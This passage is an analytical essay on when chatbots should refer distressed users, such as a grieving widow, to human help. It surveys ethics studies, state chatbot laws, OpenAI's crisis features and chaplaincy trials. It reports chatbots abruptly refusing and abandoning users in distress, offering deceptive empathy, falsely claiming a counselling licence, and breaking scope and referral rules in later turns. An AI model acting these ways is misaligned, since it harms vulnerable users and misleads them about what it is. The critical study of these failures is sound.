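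A vote like this measures agreement, and good advice can still fail in practice. Also, 45% of the depression panellists taught the first-aid course, so they already knew its contents.

According to the referral rules compiled by Benson and colleagues, first aiders should point people to professionals when symptoms are severe, last a long time or interfere with daily life. They should give information about help even to someone who hesitates, but shouldn't try to diagnose the person or overwhelm them with information.

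The duration rule suits depression better than grief, because four months of depression is a good reason to see a doctor. The widow's four months of grief are not a good reason to refer her. Better reasons would be danger, or signs that she has stopped eating, sleeping or leaving the house.

The panel of professionals wanted first aiders to mention evidence-based online or telephone services, which is roughly what a chatbot does when it supplies a hotline number. The panel with experience of depression didn't endorse that. It wanted first aiders to offer to check in on someone who refuses professional help, but too few professionals agreed for the statement to pass. Preferences also differ between countries. *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines for depression* describes a Chinese version with its own advice on autonomy and the role of the family.

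### What a chatbot lacks

Before holding a chatbot to any of these standards, it helps to compare its position with that of the people who normally meet them.

| | Therapist | Hospital chaplain | First aider | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Usually required | Board certification | None needed | None |
| Liability | Licensing board and malpractice claims | Employer and certifying board | Mostly informal | At most, the company behind it |
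| Continuity | Regular sessions and notes | Shared record, repeat visits | Usually knows the person already | Whatever the product stores |
| Follow-up | Can phone the client | Can return to the bedside | Can phone or call round | Usually waits for the user to write |

Neither first aiders nor chatbots need a licence, so on paper first aiders look like the closest match. But a chatbot has only what the user types, whereas first aid relies on friends, relatives and colleagues, who can see that someone has lost weight and can visit the next morning.

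### The therapist standard

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, judged chatbots as if they were therapists. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions telling language models to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, then tested them in 110 sessions with themselves as clients. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real transcripts. The result was a list of fifteen ethical violations under five headings:

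- Lack of contextual adaptation: rigid use of one method, and advice that ignored the client's life and culture.
- Poor collaboration: lecturing, imposing solutions, endorsing harmful beliefs, and blaming clients for their own distress.
- Deceptive empathy: phrases such as "I understand", and posing as a companion.
- Unfair discrimination: gender, cultural and religious bias. One client's account of shame over a minority faith's ritual set off a content warning.
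- Poor safety and crisis management: mishandled crises, failure to recognise limits and refer, abandonment, and greater risk for users who know too little to spot a bad reply.

One simulated client wrote at 3:30 a.m. that days like this felt lonely and too depressing. The chatbot replied that it could not provide the help the client needed and advised talking to a professional or someone trusted. A psychologist called this unethical because the client had already described being rejected and the chatbot rejected them again. The psychologist wanted the chatbot to give the 988 number and explain its limits, and to do both with some compassion.

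The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all long superseded, and no human counsellors went through the same review for comparison. More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against Chinese ethics codes. The models broke rules on competence, scope and referral in 62% of 120 scenarios. They did so in the first reply only 15% of the time. When the first reply was acceptable, they broke the rules later in 55% of cases, so checking only first replies would miss most of the failures.

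The standard for therapists is too demanding to be a general standard for chatbots, and it includes duties that don't fit them. Some of these duties depend on a professional having a licence to lose. In a statement quoted in IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards*, Iftikhar said that human therapists answer to governing boards and can face malpractice claims, while "there are no established regulatory frameworks" for chatbots that commit the same violations.

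I would be wrong, however, to drop the therapist standard for products that claim to offer therapy.

A company that advertises a therapist's benefits should accept a therapist's duties, even if it adds a disclaimer. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a Character.AI persona named "Therapist" that had taken part in more than 40 million conversations. It claimed to be a licensed counsellor, above a small-print instruction to users to treat everything it said as fiction.

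### Chatbots as bridges

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose that a chatbot should be a bridge to human support. They surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About a third of the users said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, a third feared judgement, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone.

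Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers call a positive action: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One user, frustrated that the chatbot offered little else, gave up and went to sleep.

Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many people in crisis aren't yet ready to act on a referral, and that the chatbot should help them get ready. It might help the user pick one person to contact and plan what to say and when. The helpline remains one of several options.

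This is good advice on *how* to refer, but the 60% figure needs careful interpretation. It includes coping skills such as breathing exercises, which don't connect anyone to another person and which the researchers class as preparation. Only 38%, about 20 people, went on to human support. The survey had no comparison group, relied on participants' memory, and recruited people who mostly liked their chatbots. Half of the paper's ten authors work at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot.

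It also provides little evidence about emergencies, since only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts at the time. Ajmani and colleagues accept that bridging may not suit someone who needs immediate escalation, but they don't specify how a chatbot should recognize that need. The two 988 questions are an obvious starting point for doing so.

A chatbot needs no licence to act as a bridge to other people, and it can do so within a single conversation. The weak point is follow-up, because a chatbot that has helped someone draft a message has no record of whether they sent it. Someone could also rehearse the same call every night and never make it. Ajmani and colleagues therefore want systems to detect repeated crisis disclosures and sustained avoidance of other people, and to respond by encouraging human contact more actively.

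### The chaplain's presence

Chaplaincy offers a different ideal. Smith and colleagues, who interviewed 22 spiritual care providers, describe care that doesn't treat people as needing to be fixed or cured, and gives them human contact in a system that can feel chaotic and impersonal. This is appealing for the widow because she may want someone to hear that she is angry with God, and a list of services would get in the way.

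Human contact is the one part of a chaplain's care that a chatbot can't supply. It can use the chaplain's technique of asking open questions, restating what the person says and not offering explanations. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work which found that chaplains thought online care should supplement in-person care and never replace it.

"Presence without an agenda" is also an idealised description of what chaplains do. Mrs A's chaplain identified a specific need, worked towards an outcome, arranged another visit and reported to the team. A chatbot that only kept the widow company, night after night, would copy the gentle part of a chaplain's job and leave out the rest.

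### When the chatbot refuses

Some chatbots respond to distress by ending the conversation. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that this causes a further harm, which they call abrupt refusal secondary harm. People who have confided in a chatbot may feel rejected or ashamed when a safety script replaces its warm replies, and they may be less willing to seek help afterwards. Ni and Yang compare this with a therapist walking out, which the counselling codes treat as abandonment. A clinician who restricts a client's freedom in an emergency, however, stays in contact with the client throughout.

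Their alternative, the Compassionate Completion Standard, has ten stages. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. When it detects risk, it slows the conversation, acknowledges the person's feelings and explains in plain language which safety rule applies. It then offers two to four safe options, such as a grounding exercise, a message to a friend or a call to a helpline. In later stages, it takes responsibility for the limit, plans the handoff with the user, checks that the plan suits them and makes clear that they can return.

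The evidence for this harm is weak. Ni and Yang rely on theories of attachment and therapy, reports of users' frustration, and one anonymous user's post about a safety warning that interrupted a supportive conversation. They present the standard as a hypothesis for others to test. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test based on Australian mental health ethics, found that how often a model refused was a poor guide to how ethically it behaved. This undermines the idea that refusing is always the safe choice, though it doesn't show that refusals harm people.

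The standard's ten stages are far too many for someone who has just taken an overdose, and even in a calmer conversation they could overwhelm the person, which first aiders are supposed to avoid. Iftikhar's psychologists would count some of the sample lines as deceptive empathy, such as one about taking a step together "within what's safe for both of us", because the chatbot is in no danger. The closing invitation to come back and keep building on what works could strengthen the reliance that Ajmani and colleagues worry about.

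A chatbot can refuse a request, such as one for information about lethal doses, and keep talking with the person who made it. It can say plainly what it won't help with, give the reason in a sentence, and go on asking whether they are safe.

### A standard that fits

For a general assistant, mental health first aid is the best starting point. First aiders don't claim clinical skill and aren't allowed to diagnose, and a chatbot can do most of what they are asked to do in text. Benson and colleagues also favour it as a guide but warn that guidelines for human helpers need interpretation before anyone applies them to a model.

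The standard needs some additions to make up for what a chatbot can't see or do. A chatbot should ask the 988 questions early, at any hint of suicidal thinking, because it can't see the person's face or surroundings. It should follow the bridging approach when it makes a referral. It can follow up only when the person writes again, unless the company pays for human staff to contact the user with their consent. Only law or contract can create liability.

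The chatbot would begin by asking the widow whether she has thought about killing herself in the past few days, and whether she has done anything to hurt herself tonight. If she has taken pills, it should tell her in as few words as possible to call emergency services immediately, and keep replying while she does. If she has suicidal thoughts but no plan, it could offer the crisis line and help her choose someone to be with tonight. If neither is true, it can ask what she meant about nobody listening, and whether there is anyone at her church she would trust with the answer. If she says no, it could ask whether she would mind if it brought the subject up again tomorrow.

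## Laws and company rules on when a chatbot must point to human help

The mental health first aid guidelines are voluntary, but several American states now make one part of them compulsory for some chatbots. The company must have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Benson and colleagues note that New York and California both treat referral as a key safety mechanism, even though researchers and clinicians haven't agreed on how a model should behave.

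### New York and California

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under the law's *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), a company may not provide an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. If the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as 988 or a crisis text line.

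The definition of an AI companion is fairly narrow. In AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an archived copy of the full statute, a companion simulates a human relationship by doing all of the following:

- remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation
- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

The law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A griefbot that recalls the widow's holidays with her husband and asks how she slept would easily fit the definition. A general assistant that mostly writes code and emails might not. If it doesn't, she could type the same sentence into both, and only the griefbot's company would have a legal duty to respond. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention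 fund.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, after New York's law. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks this definition may include multipurpose assistants and tutors. When a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, much the same trigger as in New York, the operator must show a notification that refers the user to a crisis service. The operator must also publish its protocol and measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

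From 1 July 2027, operators must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data, but the counts will be hard to interpret, because a rise could come from more users in danger, a more accurate classifier or one that raises more false alarms. The statute also limits the report to the referral count and a description of the company's protocols, so the office won't receive the number of users, which it would need to calculate a rate, or learn whether people contacted the service.

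Some of the wording of California's law could do harm. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and the yearly report must cover protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Legislators presumably wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but the second phrase, read literally, would discourage a chatbot from asking the widow whether she is thinking of killing herself. Every 988 counsellor has to ask that question. A cautious company lawyer could take the phrase as a reason to have the chatbot give a hotline number and end the discussion.

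### The laws of 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although its list names eleven, including New York and California. All of them require a protocol for suicidal ideation or self-harm. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, the protocol must also cover expressions of harm to others or imminent violence, and in Georgia and Washington it must also cover eating disorders.

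Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the most interesting for referral because it covers what happens after the hotline number. As Gluck sets it out, the companion must first give the user a referral to 988 with contact details and a link, or optionally a youth line if the operator identifies the user as under 25. If the person keeps expressing suicidal thoughts or intent, the companion must provide "additional intervention", which the operator has to design using clinical best practice and expertise. The law doesn't define that intervention. It could mean asking about a plan, helping the user choose someone to call, or showing the same number in a larger font. Still, Oregon at least recognises that many people will read a hotline number and go on typing. (It also exempts software that only supports patient care in a facility, so a hospital's own chatbot may fall outside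 the law.)

Washington's law takes effect the same day. It lets either an automated system or a human make the referral, and requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it. Both states require operators to publish their yearly number of referrals.

California then passed a second law, for children, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) describes that bill as banning chatbots for under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations.

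The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves the general protocol of 2025 in place and adds a second level of response for children from 1 July 2027. Any operator that admits children must give them a clear and timely referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

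- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or another crisis helpline

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets a company choose the helpline connection instead. The duty to tell a parent is firmer once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed after conversations with the chatbot, though it applies only where practicable.

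The helpline option is the closest any of these laws comes to a warm handoff, but a button that dials 988 would probably satisfy it, and the child would still have to explain everything again to a stranger. The trigger also depends on what the operator determines, so a company with a poor classifier would have to give the second response less often. Independent audits and a risk assessment before each major release should limit this problem.

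Adam's Law also covers conversations that are not emergencies. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with a professional or another suitable adult. The chatbot also may not try to diagnose or treat the child, with an exception for regulated medical devices. An operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the child protections to everybody, so adults could benefit from some of them too.

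### Illinois and the ban on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* regulates therapy services rather than emergencies. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administration and for background tasks such as organising possible referrals. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, issue treatment plans that they haven't reviewed, or detect emotions or mental states.

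The act imposes no duty to refer people in crisis, and its ban on detecting mental states may hinder such referrals. A therapist's appointment bot that detected and flagged a suicidal message would arguably violate the act.

It is unclear how far the ban applies to general assistants. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could include comforting the widow if read broadly. A company would argue that it never offered her therapy, and the act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

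The law also exempts religious counselling and peer support, reflecting its stated aim of respecting people's access to faith-based and community support. The religious exemption covers clergy, pastoral counsellors and other religious leaders acting within their religious duties. A chatbot that speaks as a saint is none of these, so its operator would have to argue that the conversation wasn't therapy.

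A narrower Californian law, AB 489, bars developers and operators from stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides an AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*. A companion called "Therapist" that claims a counselling licence, like the one Iftikhar and colleagues found, would be an obvious target.

### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

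Companies also make their own rules, which can go further than the law. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, warns that chatbot products detect and respond to risk "in different, often opaque, ways". It wants shared guidance for the industry, starting with suicide and self-injury.

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT are spread over several documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers building on the model can override. A companion app's developer could therefore switch off a referral rule if it were only a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a formal framework for model behaviour, but a model can fall short of it.

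According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international helpline directory elsewhere. The app can also show a "Help is available" message with crisis details. Under OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, ChatGPT should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

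OpenAI's policy is broader than the statutes in the sources of help and kinds of distress it covers. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* has ChatGPT guide people towards friends, family or a mental health professional "when appropriate", and covers psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on AI as well as suicide. Under this policy, ChatGPT could refer a widow to her sister or her doctor. The policy doesn't specify when a referral is appropriate, and it doesn't mention chaplains or priests among the people it lists.

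A single message may not show that someone is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes the notes, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests on hard cases spread over several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how often the responses were safe before or after the change.

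In principle, the summaries could help with follow-up, since ChatGPT might otherwise have no memory of the widow's conversations from previous nights. But they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so her promise to ring her priest on Sunday would fall outside them.

### Trusted Contact

The feature that goes furthest beyond a phone number is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May. It lets an adult choose one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in danger. It works like this:

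1. The user names the contact in ChatGPT's settings, and the contact has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
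4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without any of the conversation.

This design is sensible because the user consents in advance, while calmer, and a person checks the system's assessment before anyone is alerted. But it is too slow for some emergencies. An hour's delay can be dangerous for someone who has taken pills, and an email sent at three in the morning may go unread for hours.

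ChatGPT's crisis contact feature also only works for people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) tested this in September. The reporter used ChatGPT but had never been prompted to set up a contact, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. When a colleague opened a new account, the sign-up process didn't mention the feature. When the reporter asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app. After she corrected it, ChatGPT confirmed that the feature existed and said users must set it up themselves.

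OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and seems suicidal. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's test was small, covering only a new account and a handful of colleagues, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't reliably offer the feature at sign-up. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency.

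Suggesting during a crisis that someone nominate a contact is a poor substitute for having them choose one beforehand. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow while very upset. People with experience of suicidal thoughts in her organisation's focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Such a person may not want to nominate anybody.

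Trusted Contact may also fail bereaved users, because the person they named may be the one who died. If the widow had set it up a year ago, she would quite likely have named her husband, and an alert would still go to his phone unless she had since changed the setting.

### Where law, policy and professional codes diverge

| Rule | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service |
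| California SB 243, in force | Same | Same, with yearly counts from July 2027 |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Give 988 details, then intervene further if it continues |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Refer to a crisis service |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Credible and imminent threat to a child | Alert a linked parent or connect to a helpline |
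| Illinois, in force | Offering therapy without a licensed professional | None: the act bans the service |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Serious concern about self-harm, if the user has enrolled | Human review, then an alert |
| Counselling codes | Client's needs exceed the helper's competence | Refer to someone suitable and avoid abandonment |

None of the laws in the table requires a chatbot company to refer someone for grief or spiritual distress alone. If the widow had written only that she had stopped praying, or that she could no longer get out of bed, these laws would not have required any company to refer her. A counsellor who was not competent to help her with either problem would have had to suggest someone who was.

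A widow's wish that she had died with her husband counts as passive ideation on the Columbia scale, but New York and California don't define suicidal ideation, so it isn't certain that their laws require a chatbot to refer her to help. A company will probably assume that they do, because missing a suicidal user can lead to fines, and in California to a lawsuit, whereas no statute discussed here penalises a company for showing a crisis number to someone who didn't need it. The laws therefore encourage over-referral, and only to crisis services.

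The laws also regulate systems, whereas the codes regulate the treatment of a particular client. New York requires a protocol that makes reasonable efforts, so one missed message isn't necessarily a violation. This is fair, since no detector catches everything. But a company could comply with the law and still fail the widow, and its published count of referrals wouldn't show that failure.

The counselling codes allow a professional to disclose confidential information about a client without consent when serious harm is likely enough. OpenAI will alert an adult's contact only if the adult signed up beforehand. This protects people who confide in a chatbot because it won't call anyone, and who might stop if it did. But if an adult never found the setting, OpenAI has no one to alert, however alarming the conversation becomes.

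## Outcome studies of chaplaincy

Neither the chatbot laws nor OpenAI's policy requires a chatbot to suggest a chaplain. How much this matters for the widow depends on how much a chaplain could help her. Researchers have studied the effects of chaplaincy mostly in hospitals, among patients and their families. They have run few randomised trials, which assign people to different kinds of care by chance so that the groups are more likely to be similar at the start.

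### Relatives of intensive care patients

Torke, Varner-Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Spiritual Care on Well-Being of Intensive Care Family Surrogates*, studied relatives instead of patients, so their trial is closer to the widow's situation than most. Between 2018 and 2021 they recruited in five intensive care units at one medical centre in Indiana. They use "surrogate" to mean the person, usually a family member, who makes medical decisions for a patient too ill to make them.

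The trial randomly assigned 192 patient-surrogate pairs to two groups. In the spiritual care group, a chaplain contacted the surrogate without waiting for a request, made scheduled visits and followed up every week. According to Physician's Weekly, the chaplain assessed the surrogate's sense of meaning, peace, relationships and self-worth, and tailored the care to the answers. If the patient died in hospital, the chaplain tried to visit or phone the surrogate within 48 hours.

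The other group received the hospital's usual care, which could include chaplain visits. According to a news release from the Regenstrief Institute (2023), where Torke works, the spiritual care group averaged four chaplain visits and the usual care group averaged two. Because the trial compared two amounts of chaplaincy, it may understate the difference between seeing a chaplain and not seeing one.

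Six to eight weeks after the patient left hospital, 128 surrogates completed the outcome questionnaires. The main one was the GAD-7, which scores anxiety from 0 to 21. The median score was 1 in the spiritual care group and 4 in the usual care group, and clinicians normally treat anything below 5 as minimal anxiety. Torke and colleagues considered 2 points the smallest important improvement. Anxiety improved by at least that much in 65.2% of the spiritual care group and 49.2% of the usual care group, a difference of about one person in six.

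ChurchLeaders' *Chaplains Offer More Than Prayers* reported that surrogates who had the extra care were "three times more likely" to improve by this amount. That misreads an odds ratio of 3.11 as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the number of people who improve divided by the number who don't. The share who improved was 65% with the extra care and 49% without it, a difference of about a third in relative terms. These unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.9, so much of the larger figure also comes from the statistical adjustment. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.18 to 8.21, which is consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a very large one.

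Spiritual well-being improved too, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.79 and a similarly wide interval. Satisfaction with spiritual care averaged 3.5 in the spiritual care group and 2.9 in the other group.

The trial's registration, Indiana University's *Chaplain Family Project Trial (CFP-RCT)*, lists many other outcomes, including depression, post-traumatic stress, religious coping and conflict over medical decisions. With so many measures, one or two could easily show a benefit by chance. Naming anxiety as the primary outcome reduces this risk, although the registration sets its measurement at three months after discharge.

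The loss of a third of the pairs before the final measurement is a bigger worry. The comparison would be misleading if surrogates who were doing badly dropped out more often from one group than the other. Surrogates also almost certainly noticed four visits from a chaplain, and gratitude for the attention might have influenced their answers.

A new pilot trial of the same care partly addresses this. UCSF's *Supporting Families in the ICU* describes a study of 64 surrogates at two more American centres with an "attention control", in which the comparison group also gets someone's time but not the spiritual care. The trial tracker Syfrah lists the start date as June 2026. The pilot is meant to test whether a full trial is feasible, so it is unlikely to settle whether relatives benefit from spiritual care or simply from company.

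### One conversation on a geriatric ward

*Healthcare Chaplaincy for Geriatric Patients* (Desmet, Dezutter and colleagues, 2024) tested a much smaller amount of chaplaincy, a single conversation of at least 15 minutes. In 2022 the researchers interviewed 416 patients in three Catholic hospitals in Flanders, Belgium. The patients' average age was 82, and just over half were widowed. A chaplain then saw 148 of them, and the other 268 had no visit. One or two days after the visits, the researchers again interviewed the 328 patients who were still available and willing.

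The chaplains were trained lay Catholics who cared for patients of any belief, and about a fifth of the patients they saw were nonbelievers. The chaplains followed no script. They acknowledged patients' feelings, helped them look back over their lives, and talked about faith when patients wanted to.

Compared with the other patients, those who saw a chaplain became less anxious, more hopeful and more at peace, and their mood improved. The estimated effect on anxiety was 0.27 points, apparently per question on a four-point scale, which would be about 1.6 points on the full 6-to-24 scale. Faith and the sense that life has meaning did not change detectably. Desmet and colleagues find this hard to explain, but suggest that one conversation is unlikely to alter the beliefs that structure a person's life, whereas anxiety can rise and fall within a day.

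Staff, relatives or the researchers referred patients who seemed to need a chaplain's visit, rather than assigning visits at random. The referred patients therefore started out more anxious, with an average score of 14.4 against 11.6 for the other patients. People picked out on a bad day tend to feel somewhat better a few days later whatever anyone does for them, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This is especially likely to have affected the results here because the interviewers made 74 of the 143 referrals whose source the chaplains recorded, often after hearing a patient's answers to the first questionnaire. The same small team then asked patients aloud how they felt after the visit, and some might have given a good report out of politeness.

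The researchers adjusted for starting scores, but this can't fully correct for the differences between patients who seemed to need a chaplain and patients who didn't. They considered it unethical to withhold a chaplain from someone in need. That is a fair objection to withholding care, but a weaker one to a short delay. The study took only a few days per patient, so some patients could have waited until after the second interview to see the chaplain.

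The referral figures are still useful. Only four patients asked for a chaplain themselves, and two more got a visit because their families asked. If older people on a ward with a resident chaplain rarely request one, a user at home probably won't think to ask either, so someone else has to suggest it. People who are reluctant beforehand may still value a visit. AAMC, the association of American medical schools, describes a 2017 study at the Erlanger hospital programme in which patients who said they wouldn't have requested a chaplain still rated the visit highly.

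### Earlier studies

Researchers have studied chaplaincy's effect on anxiety more often than its effect on most other outcomes, with mixed results. Besides their own study, Desmet and colleagues list three studies in which anxiety fell after chaplains' visits, including the Indiana trial, and three in which spiritual care from chaplains or volunteers had no effect on it. The older studies differ widely in whom they enrolled and how much care they offered.

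| People studied | Care | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with chronic lung disease, 2001 | Daily chaplain visits | Less anxiety, a shorter stay and higher satisfaction |
| Residents of a retirement community, 2001 | Weekly chaplain visits for six months | Depression fell, then rose again within three months of the last visit |
| Heart bypass patients, 2008 | Chaplain visits | No effect on anxiety or hope, but more positive religious coping |
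| Older people in a rehabilitation unit, 2020 | Chaplain visits, studied from past records | No effect on mood, pain, physical function or discharge |
| Belgian hospital patients, 2023 | Chaplain visits, without random assignment | More peace, no effect on anxiety |

The lung disease study was a small pilot, but HealthCare Chaplaincy's *Literature Review*, from about 2011, called it the only randomised trial to have documented a benefit from chaplains' care. In the heart bypass trial, patients used their religion more positively to cope after seeing a chaplain, but were no less anxious and no more hopeful. Whether that counts as a success depends on the reason for the referral. It might be the most important result for a patient who feels abandoned by God, but it would disappoint a doctor who wanted the patient to be calmer.

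The table is only weak evidence that frequent visits work and occasional ones don't. The studies are few and small, they cover very different people, and the geriatric patients in Flanders improved after a single conversation.

In the retirement community study, residents' depression fell while a chaplain visited every week and returned when the visits stopped. In the comparison group, which had very little contact with a chaplain, depression rose throughout. This could mean that spiritual care helps only while it continues, or that lonely people are happier when somebody visits them. HealthCare Chaplaincy pointed out that the satisfaction studies had the same ambiguity, because nobody had checked whether trained volunteers or other professionals would have done as well.

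### What the questionnaires measure

A patient-reported outcome measure is a questionnaire on which people rate their own condition, without a clinician interpreting their answers. Most of those in chaplaincy research come from medicine or psychology. The Scottish Patient Reported Outcome Measure, published in 2017, was the first validated one made specifically for chaplains' work. It asks how often, from never to always, a person has been:

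- honest with themselves
- anxious (which counts against the total)
- positive in outlook
- in control of their life
- at peace

The total score ranges from 0 to 20. It rose among the Belgian patients who saw a chaplain and also in a study of chaplains in primary care, but the primary care study had no comparison group.

The total score is hard to interpret because it combines five such different things. If a chaplain helps the widow admit how angry she is with God, she may become more honest with herself and less at peace, which would leave her total unchanged after what might have been a very good conversation. Desmet and colleagues see a similar problem and suggest that the questionnaire may work better for screening, or that researchers should analyse each item separately.

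Three of the four questions about faith in the FACIT-Sp-12, a common scale of spiritual well-being, don't suit people for whom religion plays no part in daily life or illness. Most of these people answer "not at all" both before and after a chaplain's visit, so the scale can't register any help they received.

Some chaplains object to measuring outcomes. *Can Outcome Research Respect the Integrity of Chaplaincy?* (2019) describes their fear that scoring outcomes will mean treating a person as a problem to fix. Other chaplains reply that all chaplains already interpret a person's situation, respond to it and hope that some good will result. This reply is convincing, at least for anyone who has to decide where to refer somebody. A chaplain can keep an open mind about where a conversation will go and still want to know whether it helped.

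The objectors have a stronger case about which outcomes researchers choose. Across the 22 studies reviewed in the same article, satisfaction with care was the outcome measured most often. In nine of them, patients and relatives whom a chaplain had visited were more satisfied with the hospital or with care overall. Hospital managers have good reason to care about satisfaction, but a satisfied patient may still be as frightened as before the visit.

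### Newer studies

A recent trial suggests that satisfaction is a poor substitute for other outcomes. In *A randomized controlled trial of a compassion-centered spiritual health intervention*, Mascaro, Palmer and colleagues (2025) randomised 16 trainee chaplains at Emory University in Atlanta to learn a compassion-based method in either the autumn or the spring. They followed both groups on their rounds over the winter, when only the autumn group had learned the method. Patients didn't know which training their chaplain had received, so the trial largely avoided the problem of people rating a treatment more highly because they know it is new.

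In the method's four stages, the chaplain calms down and prepares, attends to the patient's emotional state, offers practices or ways of thinking that encourage compassion, and recalls what the patient can draw on afterwards. Right after the conversation, the 46 patients whose chaplain had learned the method averaged 4.1 on a depression scale from 0 to 21, compared with 6.1 for the 55 patients who saw the other chaplains.

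That is a moderate difference, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The scale also asks about the past week, which a chaplain's visit can't change. Mascaro and colleagues suggest that patients felt better after the conversation and so remembered the week more favorably. If so, the trial detected a change in mood over minutes or hours and can't show whether it lasted until the next day.

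Patients' ratings of their experience with the chaplain had almost no correlation with how depressed they were afterwards (−0.09). The correlation with the chaplain's language was somewhat stronger. Patients were less depressed when the chaplain used more words such as "we" and "you", more words about other people, fewer negations and fewer uses of "I". A chatbot could easily copy that vocabulary, but Mascaro and colleagues studied words spoken by a person at the bedside, and they don't believe that word choice alone makes a chaplain effective.

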